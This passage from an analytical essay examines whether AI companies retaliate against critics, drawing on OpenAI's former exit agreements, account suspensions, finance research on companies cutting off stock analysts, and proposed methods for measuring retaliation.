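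Nvidia had a commercial purpose, since free review cards are a form of marketing and a company may prefer to give them to people who cover the feature it is trying to sell. The penalty was also mild, because the channel could still get cards from other manufacturers. But Nvidia offered to reconsider if the reviewers changed what they published, which leaves little doubt that it was punishing their editorial judgement. It was probably within its rights to do so.

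Lal and Franco say that companies had treated many other outlets this way, usually by ignoring a reviewer without explanation. If so, Nvidia got into trouble mainly because it put its reason in writing. The email gave other reviewers something to quote, whereas a reviewer whose messages go unanswered can't prove that anything happened.

### Why nobody admits it

AI companies may rarely retaliate, they may retaliate but give other reasons, or critics may hold back and leave companies little to punish. The lack of admissions hardly helps to decide between these explanations. If a company that cuts off a critic for criticising it had a 2 per cent chance of admitting this, 50 such cases would still produce no admission 36 per cent of the time.

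METR kept its access after its critical reviews, which is some evidence that companies seldom retaliate, at least against prominent evaluators. A company can avoid admitting anything by giving no reason, as Midjourney reportedly did when it banned Tim Boucher. The best evidence that critics held back criticism comes from the documents OpenAI gave to departing employees.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

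Until May 2024, OpenAI's paperwork allowed it to reclaim pay that former employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Much of their pay came as "units", a form of equity that vests over time and then normally belongs to the employee. According to Business Insider, equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay and can eventually be worth millions of dollars.

In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told one departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Anyone who signed gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, expressly including whistleblowing and retaliation claims. Signers could still report the company to a government agency, but generally gave up any money that might result.

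The release also prohibited "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It made no exception for true statements and had no end date. It did preserve some rights that employees cannot legally sign away, such as the right to act together over working conditions.

Former employees who refused to sign the agreement could lose their units immediately. Those who signed could still lose them years later over an interview, because OpenAI could recover the units and its legal fees if it proved that they had broken the agreement. Disputes went to arbitration.

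Under the agreement, the former employee could discuss its terms only with a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family, unless the law required further disclosure. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the restrictions in May 2024, and *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report and Sam Altman's reply. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the situation one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

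Vox then published the documents. Hasnain quotes Vox's report that Jason Kwon, who later defended the subpoenas to nonprofits, told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon's name was on the exit letter that demanded a signature within 60 days. Gizmodo reports that Altman had signed some of the provisions on taking back equity and that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the secrecy agreement. It also reports that some employees got only a week to decide.

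Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign a lot of legal paperwork they haven't read closely. Kwon's claim is harder to accept, because he was general counsel when he signed the letter, which is barely a page long and makes the demand in one plain sentence.

On 23 May, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, and said it would remove the clause from its standard paperwork.

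Employers often ask departing staff to give up legal claims and promise not to disparage the company, usually in exchange for severance they would not otherwise get. OpenAI instead offered people equity they had already earned. Business Insider, citing Vox's report, quotes Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, calling a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". A wish to avoid lawsuits would explain the waiver of claims, but not a lifelong ban on criticism.

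Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back any units, even if true, is almost no evidence of how much criticism the clause prevented, because OpenAI had no reason to penalise people who obeyed it. A year later, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, who had since joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in an attached declaration of lying to staff about his part in OpenAI's practices. These former employees were willing to criticise OpenAI once it had lifted the restriction, though some might have done so anyway.

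The agreements also left the public record incomplete. Anyone who counted AI companies' penalties for criticism in 2023 would have missed this one, which had been in OpenAI's paperwork for about four years, because the people who knew about it could lose their equity for describing it.

### How cases stay hidden or become famous

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to become known. Confidential settlements hide strong cases in particular, because a company has the most reason to pay for silence when the evidence against it is damaging. Private arbitration can hide strong cases too.

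Other cases stay unknown because critics are afraid to speak publicly. In October 2025, after the subpoenas became public, TechCrunch reported that nonprofit leaders had asked it for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Nathan Calvin of Encode spoke under his own name, but wrote in a post that thezvi reproduces that going up against OpenAI was "terrifying". These accounts are good evidence that people were afraid, but they don't show how often companies retaliate, because a single well-known subpoena can frighten many groups that never receive one.

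Anonymity also keeps cases out of the record. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says more insiders are raising concerns anonymously. It quotes a partner organisation, The Signals Network, as saying that many do so because they fear retaliation. A company can't easily punish someone it can't identify, so an insider who stays anonymous never appears as a victim, even if the company would have dismissed her had it known who she was.

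Fame can make an ordinary suspension look like retaliation. Peter Steinberger's brief suspension set off conspiracy theories, but according to Claw Times, he thought he had triggered it by working on a way for OpenClaw to use Claude, after Anthropic's Boris Cherny had told him that an earlier block was a bug in a classifier.

No AI Lockout, a campaign against unexplained bans, describes a founder who lost access to Claude after receiving a notice much like Steinberger's. He appealed and sent several more emails over three or four weeks. The campaign says that no human answered and that Anthropic did not identify any particular conduct in its final reply. This is only his side, and he may have broken a rule. Hardly anyone has heard of him, whereas Steinberger's suspension made the news.

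Anger also affects how people describe what happened to them. An engineer who admires a company and receives a vague suspension notice will probably report a bug. A critic who receives the same notice has reason to suspect punishment, and journalists have more reason to call her. A collection of alleged retaliation cases will therefore include some ordinary errors that happened to critics and leave out the same errors when admirers reported them as bugs.

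### Coincidences among 2,000 critics

Some critics will lose their accounts every year even if no company retaliates. Suppose that 2,000 people publicly criticise an AI company while using its models, and that each publishes a critical post every four weeks. Of these critics, 1,600 use the models as other customers do, and the company closes 0.5 per cent of such accounts a year. The other 400 test models for faults, which looks more like abuse, and the company closes 8 per cent of theirs. All these rates are invented, and the company pays no attention to what anyone has written. It will still close

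1,600 × 0.005 + 400 × 0.08 = 8 + 32 = 40

critics' accounts in a year. If the closures fall at random, a quarter of them, or ten, will come in the week after a critical post.

Now suppose 80 per cent of those ten closures become public, because the timing looks suspicious, but only 10 per cent of the others do.

| When the company closed the account | Closures | Chance of becoming public | Public cases |
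|---|---|---|---|
| Within a week of a critical post | 10 | 80 per cent | 8 |
| At any other time | 30 | 10 per cent | 3 |
| All | 40 | 28 per cent | 11 |

Newspaper readers would learn of 11 critics who lost their accounts that year, eight of them within days of criticising the company. That would look like a policy of punishing critics, even though the company in this example has no such policy.

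Assuming that closures are randomly timed probably understates how many would look suspicious. Testers often publish right after an intensive round of tests, when a filter is also most likely to flag them. If half of the testers' closures came in the week after a post, the number of suspicious-looking closures would rise from 10 to 18.

Real retaliation can go unnoticed in these counts. Suppose the company also punishes five critics that year, each within a week of a post, and three of them stay quiet because they have settled or are afraid. The number of publicly known cases rises from 11 to 13, and the number that follow a post rises from eight to ten. That second number would vary by about three in either direction from year to year by chance, so nobody could detect the five punishments by counting news stories.

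Collecting more stories would not solve this problem, because the same factors would determine which ones become known. An investigator needs to know how many critics there are, how many kept their accounts, and what happened to similar users who had not criticised the company.

### What happened to stock analysts

Researchers in finance have studied a similar question with far more data. Analysts at brokerage firms publish ratings that advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. They need information from the company's managers, who can refuse to meet them or take their questions. A lower rating is criticism with an exact date and a standard scale, so it is much easier to study than a blog post.

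Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, could not directly observe analysts' access to managers, so they inferred it from the analysts' earnings forecasts. They assumed that an analyst who gets more information from managers will predict the company's earnings more accurately than her competitors. They compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after she issued a rating. According to the University of Washington (2006), the study covered about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Relative accuracy improved significantly less for analysts who lowered a rating than for those who raised one.

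The difference was clearest before October 2000, when a federal rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, began forbidding companies from giving important information only to selected analysts. Chen and Matsumoto found no statistically significant discrimination afterwards. The rule may have worked, or they may have had too little data to detect a smaller effect, since only about a fifth of the period they studied came after it.

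Their method works only if forecast accuracy is a good measure of access, and Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) list the study among those that measure access indirectly. An analyst may lower a rating because the company has become harder to predict, or may follow it less closely afterwards. In either case, her forecasts would become less accurate even if managers treated her as before.

In *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, Soltes (2012) examined one large company's internal records of which analysts had spoken privately with its senior managers. Analysts who had done so were more likely to write reports, but their earnings forecasts were not significantly more accurate. If that is true elsewhere, a company could cut off a critic without any visible effect on her forecasts. Soltes warns that one company's records may not represent others.

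Mayew (2008) measured access more directly in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*. Companies hold telephone calls after announcing their results, and managers can choose whose questions to take. Using transcripts from after the disclosure rule, Mayew found that analysts who rated a company more favourably were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who had lowered a rating lost access relative to those who had changed one in other ways, but only if they were less prestigious.

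Transcripts don't show which analysts were waiting to speak. An analyst who has just told clients to sell may have fewer questions, and a prestigious one may try harder to get a turn. Still, the before-and-after comparison removes many fixed differences between analysts, and *Playing Favorites* (2025) confirms the general pattern in later data. It gives the example of Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, which had 11 analysts covering it in April 2007 but let only a select few take part in its call.

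The published version of that research, *Casting Conference Calls*, suggests a different motive. Companies that disproportionately called on optimistic analysts later had more disappointing earnings and more often had to correct their accounts. Betting against those companies and on the others would have earned up to almost 18 per cent a year. The managers may therefore have been avoiding hard questions while they had bad news to hide. An analyst shut out for that reason is being suppressed, and her earlier rating matters only because it predicts what she will ask.

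Westphal and Clement (2008), in *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, studied executives' favours to analysts as well as their punishments. They surveyed and interviewed analysts and chief executives from 2000 to 2004, according to the International Business Times, and 63 per cent of the analysts said they had received favours from executives. The most common favour, according to Salmon, was an introduction to an executive at a rival company. Westphal and Clement found that executives retaliated against analysts who issued negative ratings, and that this could deter other analysts from issuing them.

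Their finding on deterrence could help explain why critics are missing, since a few punishments could prevent many negative ratings. But survey answers depend on who replies and how they interpret events. An analyst whose calls go unanswered after a downgrade may blame the downgrade when the manager was busy.

IR Impact's *Companies deter sell-side objectivity* (2005) describes a survey of 732 American analysts. Nearly 40 per cent said they had felt cut off by a company after lowering its rating, and 6 per cent said a company had threatened to suspend its banking relationship with their firm. An analyst may lower dozens of ratings in a career, so this doesn't mean that companies retaliated after 40 per cent of downgrades. A research manager at one investment bank told the same publication that companies generally understood they could do nothing about an accurate but unfavourable report.

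Some companies have admitted to a pollster that they would retaliate against critical analysts. In a survey by Tempest Consultants for Reuters, reported by PR News, 47 per cent of companies said they would respond to a "sell" recommendation by excluding the analyst's bank from their financing projects. A quarter said they would temporarily exclude the analyst from briefings. These companies were describing what they intended to do, and some managers may have exaggerated. Even so, it seems unwise to conclude from AI companies' public silence that they have never considered retaliating.

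The analyst studies make it plausible that large companies sometimes punish criticism through small losses of access, such as an unreturned call. They provide much less evidence about complete exclusion, which is what people usually allege against AI companies. If Mayew's result on prestige also holds for AI companies, their treatment of well-known critics will make them look more tolerant than they are.

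### Complaints to government agencies

Official complaint statistics don't show how often employers retaliate, or even what share of complaints are justified, although agencies investigate each case. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles retaliation complaints under many whistleblower laws, and the EEOC handles those under Title VII. Both agencies formally uphold only a small share of the complaints they receive.

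Suppose 10,000 employees report wrongdoing at work and their employers retaliate against 500 of them. Only 100 of the 500 complain to an agency. Another 300 people sincerely complain of retaliation, but their employers acted for other reasons. Of these 400 complaints, the agency upholds ten, the parties settle 80, and the agency dismisses the rest or the employees withdraw them. The agency has upheld 2.5 per cent of complaints, although 25 per cent were justified and employers retaliated against 5 per cent of the people who reported wrongdoing.

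A settlement usually leaves the motive unresolved, and an agency may dismiss a true complaint because it arrived late or the evidence is in the employer's files. A justified complaint can also fail under a strict legal standard, as Marta's would have under Title VII.

The figures also leave out suspended customers, subpoenaed nonprofits and evaluators whose contracts have lapsed, since they are not employees.

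### How to study AI companies

A useful study would start with a list of people rather than incidents. Researchers could choose 1,000 critics of AI companies, including many with small audiences, record what access each of them had, and follow them all for two years. This would capture the critics who kept their accounts, whose cases never appear in the news.

The comparison group should be people who use the models in the same way as the critics but publish praise or nothing at all. Whoever matches people across the two groups should not know which of them are critics.

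Many testers use several companies' models, so account closures can also be compared across companies. Suppose 400 critics of company A also have accounts with company B, which they have never criticised. In a year, A closes 24 of their accounts and B closes 16. Among 400 similar testers who have criticised neither company, A closes 12 and B closes 8. Both companies close twice as many accounts among the critics as among the other testers, and A closes one and a half times as many as B in both groups. The likely explanation is that A is stricter and the critics run riskier tests. If A had closed 40 of the critics' accounts and the other three numbers were the same, retaliation would be a much better explanation. In practice, it would be hard to find 400 people who criticise only one AI company.

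Account closures may also be too rare to study. If a company closes 2 per cent of ordinary testers' accounts a year and 4 per cent of critics', researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many critics testing models. Mayew avoided this problem by studying questions on calls, which are frequent. A study of AI companies could similarly track whether they answer a researcher's emails, approve her applications for research credits or invite her to try a model before its release.

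Soltes's study suggests that internal records would be better still. If a company agreed, an embedded evaluator such as METR could take a list of critics and matched users and check whose accounts an employee had looked up by name. It could then publish a total for each group without revealing anyone's data. A company that had never retaliated would have an obvious reason to agree, but a refusal would prove little, because the search could expose security methods.

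None of this would count the critics who keep quiet. Asking them directly may not work, because someone afraid to criticise a company may also be afraid to say so in a survey. Social scientists sometimes use a *list experiment* instead. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many apply to them, not which ones. The other half see the same three and a fourth: "I have withheld criticism of an AI company for fear of losing access." If the first group reports an average of 1.40 true statements and the second 1.65, about 25 per cent of respondents have probably withheld criticism, and the researchers can estimate this without any individual having to say so. The method is imprecise. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent.
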